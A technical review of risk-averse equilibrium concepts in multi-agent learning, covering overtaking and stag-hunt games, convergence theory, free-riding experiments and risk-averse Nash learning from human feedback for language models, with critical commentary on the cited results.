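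In the overtaking game, players who only just satisfy the condition behave as follows in equilibrium.

| β | Smallest η | Chance of overtaking | Chance of a blocked road | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 100 | 47% | 22% | −4.8 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 23% | 5.4% | 3.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.2% | 0.05% | 5.2 |

A designer who wants only slightly cautious drivers has to make them choose nearly at random, and they then block the road more than a fifth of the time. At β = −1, the drivers avoid almost all collisions and earn more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

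The true boundary may be less strict. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study when the four-player game is monotone, which roughly means that each player's effect on its own incentives outweighs its effect on the others'. A strictly monotone game has a unique equilibrium, and fast algorithms can find it. For entropic risk with a log-barrier, their condition holds if each player's η exceeds a quarter of the other player's 1/|β|. With equal parameters, this allows η to be a quarter of what the earlier theorem requires, but it still rules out the approach to Nash equilibrium.

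The risk measure and the regulariser must also be compatible. If we combine entropic risk with ordinary quantal response errors, no finite ξ is large enough, because the distortion cost curves too sharply as a probability approaches zero. Mazumdar and colleagues cover those errors with a different risk measure, whose cost is (1/τ) Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/dⱼ), where a higher τ means more risk aversion and ξ is 1/τ. CVaR falls outside the theorem because its adversary faces a hard limit instead of a continuous cost, so the theorem cannot be used to fix the CVaR cycle.

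With more than two players, each player's η must be at least the sum of the ξ values from the other players' risk aversion. If everyone has the same ξ, this minimum is (n − 1)ξ for n players, so players in larger groups must choose more randomly. The proof still requires D to be jointly convex. Entropic risk satisfies this with one opponent but not with two or more, because D then compares the adversary's distribution with a product of several strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues also prove a version for action-dependent risk aversion, under stricter conditions.

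### The fit to human play

Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether the guaranteed region can describe people, who might be too rational or too tolerant of risk to fall inside it. They used average human play in 13 games, the twelve from Selten and Chmura's experiment and one from Goeree and colleagues. For every game, they found parameters inside the region that reproduce the average strategies to within 1 per cent.

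This shows that the region is large enough, but it only weakly tests RQE as a theory of behaviour, because four adjustable numbers have to match only two observed frequencies. Each player has its own η and its own level of risk aversion, and these parameters can change from game to game. Mazumdar and colleagues also saw deviations of about 2 per cent over some 20 runs, which is more noise than the reported accuracy suggests. A stronger test would estimate the parameters from some of the games and use them to predict play in the others, or estimate them from people's choices between lotteries, as Goeree and colleagues did.

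### Games with many moves

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine both their immediate rewards and the probability of each next state. Mazumdar and colleagues let players be averse to risk from both the other players' choices and the random transitions between states, with a separate adversary for each. If the game has a fixed number of steps, they solve it backwards from the last step, where each state is a matrix game whose RQE gives the value of reaching that state. These values become part of the rewards one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Since the condition on η doesn't depend on rewards, parameters that satisfy it work in every state at every step.

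This assumes that the players know the chances of moving between states. If they don't, they can estimate them from a simulator, sampling N times for each combination of a state and everyone's actions. With high probability, no player can then gain more than about

8HL √((S/N) × log term)

by changing its strategy at one step. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states, and L measures how quickly the environmental penalty responds to errors in the estimated chances. To halve the error, the players need four times as many samples. The number of combinations is a more serious obstacle, because it multiplies with each additional player. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

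The main test was a six-by-six grid in which two agents try to reach their goals without falling off a cliff. The reward is −2 for the cliff and 1 for a goal. An agent moves as intended 90 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent when the agents are close together. Mazumdar and colleagues compared two sets of parameters. With one, agent 2 was so cautious that it stayed out of the way and never reached its goal. With the other, it took the riskier path to its goal while agent 1 waited in a corner for it to pass. The behaviour makes sense, but the algorithm had full information about the grid, so the test didn't involve learning from samples. For this grid, a 200-step game and L = 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 under the error bound would take about six trillion samples per combination.

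Zhang and Mazumdar extend RQE to games with no final step, in which players discount future rewards. Since there is no final step to work backwards from, they start with a guess at the value of every action in every state. They then repeatedly solve the matrix game in each state and use the results to improve the guess. This is a form of Q-learning, although their stated update uses the true transition probabilities rather than samples. The method converges if each update brings any two guesses closer together. That depends on how much the equilibrium moves when the estimated rewards change, and in a strongly monotone game the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to the change.

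The convergence theorem requires the discount factor, which is the weight on a reward one step later, to be no more than

α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)),

where α measures how strongly monotone the game is, L limits how fast the distortion cost changes, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions.

The theorem's other assumptions are inconsistent as stated. It requires the distortion cost to be a metric, so going from one strategy to another through a third never costs less than going directly. But strong monotonicity requires the cost to be strongly convex, so moving halfway costs less than half as much as moving all the way. Two half-steps would then cost less than one full step, which a metric doesn't allow. The proof doesn't need the cost to be a metric if the cost changes at a limited rate as the opponent's strategy changes. A multiple of the squared distance between the two strategies meets this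 requirement. But with that cost and two actions per player, the discount factor can't exceed 1/9, whatever the other parameters. A reward two steps away would count for at most about 1 per cent of its value, so the guarantee covers only extremely short-sighted players. Zhang and Mazumdar report no experiments showing whether the method works beyond this limit.

Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to the methods that programmers use in large problems. In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, agents adjust a strategy and an estimate of its value together, instead of solving a matrix game exactly at every update. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* represents values as weighted sums of features, so that agents can generalise between similar states. Both methods use approximate values, so they benefit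 from the smoothness of RQE. A small error in the estimated rewards moves the RQE of a strongly monotone game only slightly, whereas it can completely change a Nash equilibrium.

### Other guarantees, and how to measure success

Some convergence results restrict the game instead of assuming imperfect choice. In *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) study players who choose from a continuous range, such as firms deciding how much to produce, and who want to limit their CVaR. The players estimate from samples how their CVaR would change if they adjusted their choice. They converge to the risk-averse equilibrium if the game is strongly monotone after the risk adjustment. A designer has to check this condition for each game, whereas the condition for RQE depends only on the agents.

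In *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fei and Xu (2024) study Markov games in which each agent has its own level of entropic risk aversion. They show that the usual definition of regret, which measures how well agents learn, can favour the most risk-sensitive agents and neglect the rest. Entropic risk gives great weight to rare outcomes, so the values of the most risk-sensitive agents are the hardest to estimate. A regret bound loose enough for them can leave the other agents with large avoidable losses. Fei and Xu propose a risk-balanced regret that corrects this bias, and an algorithm whose regret under the new definition is close to the lowest possible.

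## Safety and cooperation among risk-averse agents

Designers add a risk penalty to protect the agent that carries it, but that agent's caution also changes other agents' rewards. It can help them, as when a driver stays in lane and makes the road safer for oncoming cars, or hurt them, as when a hunter avoids the stag and leaves a partner to face it alone. The first large simulations of RAE included a game of each kind, and the penalty affected the players in the two games very differently.

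### Two cars on a busy road

Slumbers and colleagues turned the overtaking game into a driving simulation. Two controlled cars travel in opposite directions, each behind three slower cars. A controlled car receives a reward of 2 for reaching the end of the road, −2 for crashing, 0.2 for travelling at a good speed and −0.1 for coming very close to another car.

This game has too many strategies to list in a table, so Slumbers and colleagues built a collection of trained programs over seven rounds. In each round, they treated the existing programs as the actions of a matrix game, found its RAE with γ = 0.5, trained a new program against that mixture and added it to the collection. They repeated the procedure with other ways of mixing the programs, training the new programs for average reward alone. In the tests, both cars used the same method.

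| Method | Average reward | Worst-case reward | Crashes in 50 episodes | Arrivals in 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 4.36 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 46 |
| Self-play (latest program only) | 0.97 | −4.80 | 38.5 | 11.5 |
| Nash | 0.85 | −4.84 | 39.5 | 10.5 |
| Trembling-hand perfect | 0.34 | −5.32 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Uniform mixture | −0.69 | −7.00 | 42 | 8 |
| Quantal response | 1.60 | −2.84 | 43 | 7 |

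The RAE cars waited behind the slow traffic until the oncoming lane was clear, then overtook. The Nash-based cars pulled out at once and usually crashed in the middle of the road. RAE cars crashed a seventh as often as the best alternative and earned the most reward.

RAE's crashes and arrivals add up to 51.5, although there were only 50 episodes. The figures are supposed to be averages over five training runs, but five whole numbers can't average 5.5, and the standard deviations look like those of two runs. Still, the gap is so large that it probably isn't due to chance.

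The other methods also did badly at their own objective, which is a bigger problem. In the mixed Nash equilibrium of the original table, risk-neutral drivers block the road about one time in nineteen. But the Nash-based cars crashed four times in five and earned far less than cars that simply waited. The Nash-based cars had probably not learned anything close to a Nash equilibrium, so the comparison partly reflects how well each method was trained.

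The penalty may also have helped for a reason unrelated to equilibrium. When Slumbers and colleagues trained a new program, they replaced each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λry,

where y is the average reward per step and λ is a risk weight, here 0.5. If y is close to zero, a crash then counts as −4 instead of −2, and an arrival counts as almost nothing instead of 2. A designer could double the cost of a crash without any theory of risk-averse equilibrium. Slumbers and colleagues did not test risk-neutral cars with a heavier crash penalty, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to RAE itself.

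### Gatherers and a stag that chases them

The second simulation is a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid with two players, one stag and two plants. A player who moves onto a plant gets 2. If both players reach the stag together, each gets 5, but a player who meets it alone loses 2. At every step the stag moves towards the nearest player. Slumbers and colleagues used the same procedure as before, with ten rounds and γ = 0.15.

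| Method | Stags caught | Gorings | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 0.48 | 5.65 | 19.87 |
| Nash | 28.11 | 4.42 | 1.09 |
| Self-play | 28.81 | 2.81 | 1.19 |
| Uniform mixture | 25.79 | 6.84 | 1.24 |

The RAE agents gave up the hunt and gathered plants. If these counts are for one player, the rewards total about 31 for an RAE agent and 134 for a Nash-based agent.

The stag gored the RAE agents 5.65 times and the Nash-based agents 4.42 times, although Slumbers and colleagues call gathering the safe solution. The difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs, so RAE may not have made the agents less safe, but it didn't make them safer. The self-play agents suffered half as many gorings. Hunting hare is safe in the usual stag hunt, but here the stag comes to the gatherers, and their only defence is a partner who will help to catch it. About 14 per cent of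 the Nash-based agents' encounters with the stag ended in a goring, compared with 92 per cent for the RAE agents.

Gathering does make an agent independent of its partner. To test this, Slumbers and colleagues paired RAE agents with Nash-based agents for 1,000 episodes. The Nash-based agents kept hunting because their strategies were fixed and they couldn't communicate, and the stag gored them many times. The RAE agents stayed safe by gathering, which meant not cooperating with the hunters. The RAE agents' safety may also have depended on the hunters, who would have drawn the stag towards themselves.

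The way training adjusts rewards may also explain the gathering. With λ = 0.15, a plant counts as 1.4 + 0.6y and a share in a stag as 1.25 + 1.5y, where y is the average reward per step. Until y exceeds 1/6, a successful joint hunt is worth less than a plant. An agent early in training could therefore learn to avoid the stag even if its partner were perfectly reliable, because an unusually large reward raises the variance and so counts as a risk.

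Slumbers and colleagues also tested RAE in coordination games with 100 and 500 actions, in which both players always receive the same reward. RAE matched the average reward of the other equilibria they plotted, with less variance. However, they left the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one a cautious group is most likely to miss, out of the plot for 100 actions because its variance was too large to fit.

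### Which convention lasts

Simulation results depend on details of training, so a theory can help predict what behavior risk-averse learners will settle on. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, gives such a theory for a population whose members meet at random and play a two-action game.

At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action. It looks at how many agents currently use each action, calculates the entropic risk of its two actions, and usually picks the better one, but occasionally picks the other by mistake. These mistakes allow the population to move from one equilibrium to the other. As they become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at whichever equilibrium is harder to leave.

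Let a be the reward when both agents hunt and b the reward for hunting alone. Let c be the reward for gathering while the other hunts, and d the reward when both gather. An agent prefers to hunt if the share of hunters is above

x* = (exp(βd) − exp(βb)) / (exp(βa) − exp(βc) + exp(βd) − exp(βb)).

In a population of N agents, it takes about N(1 − x*) mistakes to end a convention of hunting and about Nx* to end a convention of gathering. If all mistakes are equally likely, hunting lasts longer when x* is below one half, and gathering does when it is above.

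Suppose hunting pays 5 with a partner and 0 without one, and gathering always pays 2. The formula becomes

x* = (exp(2β) − 1) / (exp(5β) − 1),

which approaches 2/5 as β goes to zero. The table shows what happens with 100 agents.

| β | Share of hunters needed | Mistakes to end hunting | Mistakes to end gathering | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 85 | 16 | Hunting |
| 0 | 40% | 60 | 40 | Hunting |
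| −0.1 | 46% | 54 | 47 | Hunting |
| −0.2 | 52% | 48 | 53 | Gathering |
| −0.5 | 69% | 32 | 69 | Gathering |
| −1 | 87% | 13 | 88 | Gathering |

Risk-neutral agents settle on hunting the stag. They switch to gathering when β falls below about −0.16, where an agent values an even chance of 5 or 0 the same as a certain 2. This is fairly mild caution, since the gamble averages 2.5 and the agent gives up only 0.5 to avoid it. But once everyone is this cautious, the group settles on gathering, and each member receives 2 instead of 5.

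Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When the payoff-dominant and maximin equilibria differ, there is a single critical value of β. A large enough population selects the maximin equilibrium if β is below this value and the payoff-dominant one if β is above it. The critical value can be positive. It is about 0.28 in the stag hunt from the start of this report, where each player gets 3 if both choose hare, so even risk-neutral agents settle on hare.

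The critical value also depends on how agents make mistakes. Under logit choice, agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more, so the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium depends on the total loss from the mistakes needed to leave it, rather than on their number. In the example with rewards of 5, 0 and 2, this moves the critical value from −0.16 to about −0.25. In a stag hunt, a hunter with a reliable partner gains a lot by hunting stag, so the mistakes that would end an established hunt cause large losses, and hunting survives a little more risk aversion.

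For games with more than two actions, Mohammadi and colleagues prove a result only for equally likely mistakes, and it needs stronger conditions. An action is strongly maximin if its worst reward is higher than anything another action could earn against it. A large population selects this action whenever β is below −(log 2)/δ, where δ is the size of that advantage. In their four-action example, δ is 2, so agents with β below −0.35 settle on an equilibrium with a reward of 5, although another has a reward of 10. They settle on the higher-reward equilibrium when β is above 0.23. These limits are sufficient but not exact. For the hunters above, the theorem guarantees gathering only when β is below −0.35, but the agents actually switch at β = −0.16.

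The long run can be extremely long. If each agent makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 40 out of 100 make one at the same time is less than one in 10⁵⁰. Agents that start out gathering will therefore keep gathering in practice, even if hunting is the long-run outcome. For a designer, the share of hunters needed for hunting to spread may matter more than which outcome is eventually selected. If 55 per cent of a new population starts out hunting, risk-neutral agents will quickly converge on hunting, while agents with β = −0.5 will quickly switch to gathering.

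### When risk attitude makes no difference

Some coordination games have an equilibrium that is both payoff-dominant and maximin, and strictly better than the alternative on at least one of these criteria. Mohammadi and colleagues call this equilibrium super-dominant and prove that a large enough population selects it regardless of its attitude to risk. For example, suppose the first action yields 4 against itself and 1 against the second, while the second yields 2 against itself and 0 against the first. The first action has the better joint reward and the better worst case, so neither an optimist nor a pessimist has a reason to switch from it.

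This follows from the formula for the first action's threshold, x*, which compares how much exp(βr) changes as r goes from b to d with how much it changes as r goes from c to a. In this game, the first interval runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 4. Since the first interval lies inside the second, exp(βr) always changes less over it, so x* stays below one half for every β.

In *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run* (2019), Nax and Newton studied how risk attitudes affect risk dominance and long-run selection. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, super-dominant equilibria are robust in both accounts when there is a single population and mistakes are equally likely. The newer work adds logit choice, populations with different attitudes to risk, and games in which payoff dominance and maximin conflict, which are the games where a designer's choice of β matters.

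Risk aversion can affect how a group divides its gains as well as their total. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 agents that prefer different equilibria. The first equilibrium gives each member of population 1 a payoff of 7 and each member of population 2 a payoff of 5, while the second gives them 4 and 6. They ran 250 simulations for each combination of risk attitudes, with 1,500 revisions per run. As population 1 became more cautious, more runs ended at the second equilibrium, where its members get less and their opponents get more. This happened because population 1's action in that equilibrium guarantees a payoff of 4 whatever population 2 does.

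### Optimism as an aid to cooperation

Risk-seeking agents might reach valuable joint outcomes that risk-averse agents would avoid. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2022 study of risk attitudes and trust by Noorani and Baras, in which more risk-seeking learners were more likely to coordinate on the higher-reward equilibrium.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the imaginary adversary with an imaginary helper. The helper can shift the agents' joint strategy towards better outcomes, with a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. With the usual penalty, this is equivalent to entropic risk with a positive β. An agent that is unsure of its partner then judges an action mostly by what it could achieve if the partner cooperated.

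One test of optimistic learners used two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The agents get the highest reward if both are at position 2, but lose 10 if one of them strays to a neighbouring position. Position 4 has a lower reward and a smaller penalty for straying. A partner that is still learning strays often, so risk-neutral learners tend to retreat to position 4 and stay there. The optimistic learners spent most of their time at position 2.

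This kind of optimism affects which equilibrium the agents reach, but it doesn't create new resting points. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if play could start in any state, a profile of pure strategies is a resting point of optimistic learning exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. When no agent randomises, the agents face no uncertainty about one another, so optimism has no effect.

The evidence from a harder task is weaker. Two agents had to keep a ball in the centre of a table that they tilted together. Over ten runs, the best optimistic method had an average return of 169.2, compared with 167.1 for ordinary learning and 167.9 for an older method that reacts less to bad news than to good. The gain over ordinary learning is about 1 per cent, or half of ordinary learning's standard deviation of 4.1. The optimistic method was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

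Whether risk-seeking agents learn to cooperate also depends on how they seek risk. In *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023), agents with an explicit bonus for risky exploration learned to cooperate in repeated versions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Agents using another risk-seeking method, which oversampled good outcomes when estimating rewards, failed to cooperate in either game. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that risk seeking works well in a one-step game, but that in longer tasks agents must at some point stop seeking high rewards and use what they have learned.

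Optimism addresses fear, which is only one of the reasons agents fail to cooperate. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) points out that agents defect out of fear in a stag hunt, but out of fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so an agent with entropic risk defects at every β. The success in the repeated version must come from what agents learn about how their partner later responds.

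A third approach tries to keep caution out of the rewards and put it into the speed of learning. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, first show that risk aversion about rewards raises the trust an agent needs before it will hunt stag, which agrees with the threshold formula. They then propose that an agent should stay risk-neutral but learn more slowly from its hunts when its partner is unpredictable. If p is the partner's recent frequency of hunting, the agent multiplies each update after a hunt by

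1 / (1 + βp(1 − p)),

where a positive β means more caution. At β = 1, this shrinks an update by at most a fifth. The aim is to stop a few random defections from destroying an established hunt.

The method can help only if the agent's baseline, its recent average reward, is above the reward for gathering. Otherwise it also slows learning from the good outcomes that would lead the agent to hunt. The results are also hard to interpret. In one experiment, agents with β = 1 cooperated stably, while ordinary learners hunted about 63 per cent of the time. In another, with very noisy partners, agents with β of 1 or 2 fell to about 50 per cent, while risk-neutral agents stayed above 90 per cent. Ganguly and colleagues describe β = 1 as risk-seeking in the first experiment and as risk-averse in the second.

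### When caution helps the group

Whether caution helps depends largely on how the cautious action affects other players. In the stag hunt, an agent that switches from hunting to gathering lowers its partner's reward from 5 to 0 if the partner hunts. In the overtaking game, a driver who stays in lane raises the other's reward from −50 to 20 if the other overtakes, and from 0 to 5 if the other stays. Risk-neutral players ignore these effects, so they overtake more often than is best for the group. A penalty that makes them hold back can correct this.

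We can work out how much too often. Suppose a large population of drivers meets at random, and a share p of them overtakes. If a blocked road costs each driver L, the average reward is

5 + 10p − (15 + L)p²,

which is highest at p = 5/(15 + L). But risk-neutral drivers keep switching to overtaking until p reaches 15/(15 + L), where the two actions pay the same. They overtake three times as often as would be best for the group, and block the road nine times as often, however severe a blocked road is.

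The next table uses the same entropic risk for both games. Each agent evaluates its actions separately, as in the model of Mohammadi and colleagues. The stag hunt payoffs are again 5, 0 and 2.

| β | Share who overtake | Chance of a blocked road | Drivers' average reward | Share of hunters needed | Hunters' long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61% | 37% | −13.1 | 37% | 5 |
| 0 | 23% | 5.3% | 3.85 | 40% | 5 |
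| −0.05 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 5.27 | 43% | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.002% | Almost zero | 5.00 | 52% | 2 |

Slight optimism barely helps the hunters, who would have chosen the stag anyway, but it is disastrous for the drivers. Slight caution prevents almost all the collisions, and the hunters still choose the stag. More caution makes both groups worse off, because drivers pass up safe chances to overtake and hunters give up the stag.

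Caution also works much less well than coordination. If drivers had a rule for who goes first, such as a traffic light, one would get 20 and the other 0, for an average of 10. This is about twice the average under the best level of caution. Without such a rule, a cautious driver who meets a bold one gets 0 while the bold driver gets 20. Caution in this game benefits other drivers, whereas in the stag hunt it hurts the partner.

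One value of β suits both games partly by luck, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. The drivers' stakes are large and the hunters' are small, so the same β makes the drivers much more careful and hardly affects the hunters. If the stag were worth 50 and the plants 20, agents with β = −0.05 would hunt only if at least 69 per cent of the others did, and would settle on gathering.

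Penalising only losses below zero would distinguish the two games more reliably. A lone hunter gets 0, which is not a loss, so a lower partial moment with τ = 0 does not change the hunt, however large γ is. In the road game, with d = 2 and γ = 0.052, it reduces the share who overtake to one in thirteen, the best rate for the group. It would affect the grid-world hunt, where a gored agent loses 2. Slumbers and colleagues tested DRAE in three games, none of them a stag hunt, so they did not check whether learning agents would keep cooperating under such a penalty.

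## Whether a risk penalty helps with unfamiliar partners and limited data

A designer who cares only about average reward may still want a risk penalty, because agents rarely work under the conditions they trained in. They may meet partners who behave differently from their training partners, or rely on payoffs estimated from a few observations. The strategy with the best average in training can then do badly, and one that depends less on partners' exact behavior or the exact payoffs can earn more.

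### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Aggregate entropic risk gives the clearest version of this argument. It is equivalent to planning against an adversary who distorts the partner's strategy at a cost, so it limits how badly the agent can do with someone new. Suppose an agent's risk-adjusted value is V with a partner who plays q. With a new partner who plays q′, its average reward is at least

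V − (1/|β|) Σ q′ⱼ log(q′ⱼ/qⱼ).

The sum measures how far the new strategy is from the old one. Maximising V raises this lower bound for every possible partner. A more negative β makes the bound fall more slowly as partners become less familiar, but it also lowers V. If the new partner takes an action that the old one never took, the sum is infinite and there is no useful guarantee.

Qu and colleagues give an example in which two agents share a chore. Both get 1 if at least one of them does it, and doing it costs an agent 0.4. The agents follow the RQE model, with entropy as the regulariser and a weight η of 0.2. When they are risk-neutral, one equilibrium has an agent who works 88 per cent of the time and a free-rider who works 20 per cent of the time. (In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed, and in a third both agents work 56 per cent of the time, but repeated best responses lead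 away from it.)

The free-rider does well unless it is paired with another free-rider, in which case the chore gets done only 35 per cent of the time. The table shows average rewards, before any risk adjustment, for agents that stay with their own partners and for agents paired at random with agents from other pairs.

| β | Chance of working | With own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
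| 0 | 88% and 20% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 61% each | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −10 | 79% each | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two free-riding equilibria disappear once β falls below about −0.83. A free-rider depends on its partner's effort, so an adversary can hurt it badly by making the partner work less. Compared with the risk-neutral pair, agents with β = −10 earn 0.05 less with familiar partners and 0.07 more with unfamiliar ones. The penalty therefore helps overall here only if agents change partners often enough.

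Qu and colleagues prove that risk aversion reduces free-riding in all symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, a shared reward and private costs. In equilibrium, the players' average costs differ by at most δ once |β| exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and grows without limit as η shrinks.

In a second theorem, players choose how much effort to contribute, and more risk-averse players contribute more. For example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Each loses half the squared distance between their total push and 1, plus half the square of its own push. In equilibrium each pushes, on average, with a force of

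1 / (3 − |β|η/2).

With η = 1, risk-neutral robots each push with a force of 1/3. The best force for the pair is 0.4 each, because a robot that pushes harder also helps the other, and the robots reach it at β = −1. When β is below about −1.71, they push so hard that they earn less than risk-neutral robots. Qu and colleagues call their result a "free-lunch" theorem, but the gain depends on risk-neutral players contributing too little. It also depends on randomness. If η is zero, the formula gives 1/3 for every β, because the adversary can't distort a predictable partner.

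### Tests with new partners

For larger tasks, Qu and colleagues replace the partner with this adversary during training. They compare this method with independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in which each agent improves its own strategy by trial and error. Both methods use the same number of interactions with the task, but training with the adversary takes roughly twice as long. In the tests, agents from separate training runs work together without further learning.

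| Task | What was new in the test | Risk-averse agents compared with standard agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooks carry onions to a pot | Partner | Higher reward, with almost no drop when partners change |
| Two chasers catch a runner | Partner, and in some tests the runner | Slightly lower reward in training, higher and steadier in tests |
| Four robots deliver goods in a warehouse | Partners, and ten robots instead of four | Equal with four robots, more deliveries with ten |
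| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | Partners | Smaller drop when partners change |

In the cooking task, the agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, but each loses 0.2 for its own moves and 2 for collisions. All 30 runs of the standard method ended in free-riding. In the risk-averse runs, free-riding disappeared once |β| was large enough.

Qu and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied pool of partners. They used 30 partners, taken from three stages of ten training runs. The partners were too alike, and the agent learned to free-ride on them.

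The adversary contributes to these gains in the cooking and chasing tasks beyond the effect of entropy regularisation, which also keeps agents from relying on one exact pattern of play. Both methods used the same entropy weight, and changing that weight alone did not make the standard agents robust in either task, though earlier work had found that it helps in Hanabi. It is less clear whether this particular adversary is needed, because the comparisons don't include a partner that stops working at random. A designer who controls both cooks could also penalise each of them for both cooks' movement, which would remove the motive for free-riding.

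Most of the new partners came from other runs of the same two methods. In the cooking task, risk-averse agents from different runs converged on the same solution, so part of their success with one another comes from a shared convention rather than an ability to work with unfamiliar partners. The unfamiliar runner and the larger warehouse team are better tests because the adversary only imitated a teammate, so neither change resembles what the agents trained for. The risk-averse agents still did better than the standard agents in both tests.

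The theory gives little assurance that training will succeed in such tasks. Qu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method converges in two-player matrix games, but when the players have the same parameters, the proof requires the entropy weight η to be at least 2.16 times the range of payoffs. With weights that high, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one at most 61 per cent of the time, even when their payoffs differ by the full range. The experiments used entropy weights of 0.1 or less.

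The last experiment used small language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models debated problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, over three rounds, and could revise their answers after seeing each other's. A pair scored only if both final answers were correct. Risk-averse training raised the score in all six pairings of different models, by a median of about 3 percentage points and at most 13.8. With an untrained partner from another model family, individual accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Neither method used an entropy term here, so entropy regularization can't explain the gains.

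However, each model was trained only once per method, and the largest gain may be partly due to an unlucky run of standard training. After standard training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 71 per cent with a 0.6-billion-parameter partner but 84.5 per cent with an even smaller partner. Risk-averse training raised the first score to 84.8 per cent, about what one might have expected from standard training.

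### Training language models on human preferences

Developers often adjust a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats this as a game between two copies of the model. Both copies answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the chance that people would prefer one answer to the other. Each copy's payoff is its chance of winning minus a penalty, with weight κ, for differing from the original model. The two chances of winning add up to 1.

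Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, use a form of action-dependent risk aversion that applies a risk measure to each response's chance of winning as the opponent's response varies. Suppose one response has a 60 per cent chance of winning whatever the opponent writes, and another has an 80 per cent chance against three quarters of the opponent's responses and no chance against the rest. Both average 60 per cent, but their CVaRs over the worst quarter of opponent responses are 60 per cent and zero.

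Horwitz and colleagues motivate the method with cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or delusions in vulnerable users. This version of the penalty doesn't address such cases directly, because the preference model has already averaged over people. If 60 per cent of people like a response and the rest find it dangerous, the preference model doesn't distinguish it from a response that everyone mildly prefers. The framework also allows risk measures over groups of people or over prompts, but most of the theory and experiments concern the opponent's responses.

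With a risk measure, the copies' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, but both copies still rank responses the same way, so a single model can train against itself. It is harder to tell whether training converges. If two versions of the model differ, the penalty for straying pulls them together. In the risk-neutral game, the preferences neither help nor hinder this, because one copy's gain is the other's loss, but with a risk measure the preferences can push the versions apart.

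Risk aversion can make a common response even more common. This happens in a game with three responses, where each always beats one of the others, loses to the third and ties with itself. As a response becomes more common, it meets itself more often, so its results become more predictable and a risk-averse player values it more. Horwitz and colleagues use λ for the maximum strength of this feedback, and prove fast convergence to a unique equilibrium if λ is below κ/2. With mild entropic risk aversion, λ in this game is at least about |β|/8. For the proof to apply, κ must therefore be at least about |β|/4, which means that a more risk-averse model has to stay closer to where it started. Training may still converge with a smaller κ.

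Horwitz and colleagues ran their experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses labeled for helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a judge model preferred it and a second model rated it safer. On ordinary prompts, the best risk-averse models were one to three points safer than a comparable risk-neutral model, with no drop in estimated human preference for their responses. The next table shows the percentage-point change in win rate on the worst quarter of prompts, relative to the best risk-neutral model.

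| Risk measure in training | Random prompts | Helpfulness conflicts with safety | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, strength 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic, strength 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Entropic, strength 5, other algorithm | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR, worst eighth | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

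Horwitz and colleagues call the risk-averse methods "Pareto-dominant", meaning at least as good on every measure and better on some. Only the first model fits that description, and seven of the twenty changes are losses. Each column also rests on only 100 prompts, so the worst quarter is 25 prompts. (The comparison is a little harsh on the third model, which uses a different algorithm from the baseline. On the worst eighth of prompts, it did better than its own risk-neutral counterpart in all four groups.)

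Some of the gain may come from sampling more opponent responses. Estimating risk requires several responses for each comparison, whereas the risk-neutral models in these tests were trained with one. Averaging over several responses would make training less noisy even without a risk measure.

Training and testing also involve different disturbances, since the models trained against the opponent's most troublesome responses but were tested on the most troublesome prompts. This may explain why, on the worst eighth of random prompts, the CVaR model trained on the worst eighth of responses unexpectedly won less often (30.8 per cent) than the one trained on the worst quarter (36.8 per cent). The risk-neutral model won 27.1 per cent of the time. Caution about opponents seems to carry over to prompts to some extent, but a designer can't choose the level of protection by setting the fraction of responses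 used in training.

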